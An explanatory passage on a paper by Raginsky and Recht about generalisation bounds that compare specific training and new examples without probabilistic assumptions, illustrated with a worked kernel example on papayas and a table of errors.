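Raginsky and Recht (2026) make the dependence on the data explicit in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*. They object that nobody can verify the usual assumption that old and new examples are independent draws from one distribution. Their bounds therefore contain no probabilities and compare a particular set of training examples with a particular set of new ones. They note that PAC-Bayes bounds and some uniform convergence bounds cannot be rewritten this way.

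Their first result concerns rules that fit the training data exactly with the function of smallest norm, where the norm measures the size of a function, much as length does for weights. For kernel methods and linear regression, it says

average squared error on new examples ≤ D² × (N_both − N_old)

Here N_old is the squared norm of the smallest function that fits the training examples, and N_both is the same quantity for the training and new examples together. D² measures how far the new inputs are from the training inputs. It is the largest average squared value that a function of norm 1 can have on the new inputs while being zero on all the training inputs.

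Suppose the newcomer has stored one papaya with the label +1, and a new papaya has a similarity of 0.99 to it, on a scale where each papaya has a similarity of 1 to itself. The fitted function predicts 0.99 for the new papaya, and D² is about 0.02. For a single new example the two sides of the bound are equal, which gives:

| Similarity | New label | N_old | N_both | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
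| 0.99 | +1 | 1 | 1.005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 200 | 3.96 |
| 0 | +1 or −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The last row is a memorisation machine with a default of 0, for which no two different papayas are at all similar. The first two rows have the same trained function, so it is equally simple in both by any measure. It predicts well in the first row because similar papayas have the same label, and badly in the second because they don't.
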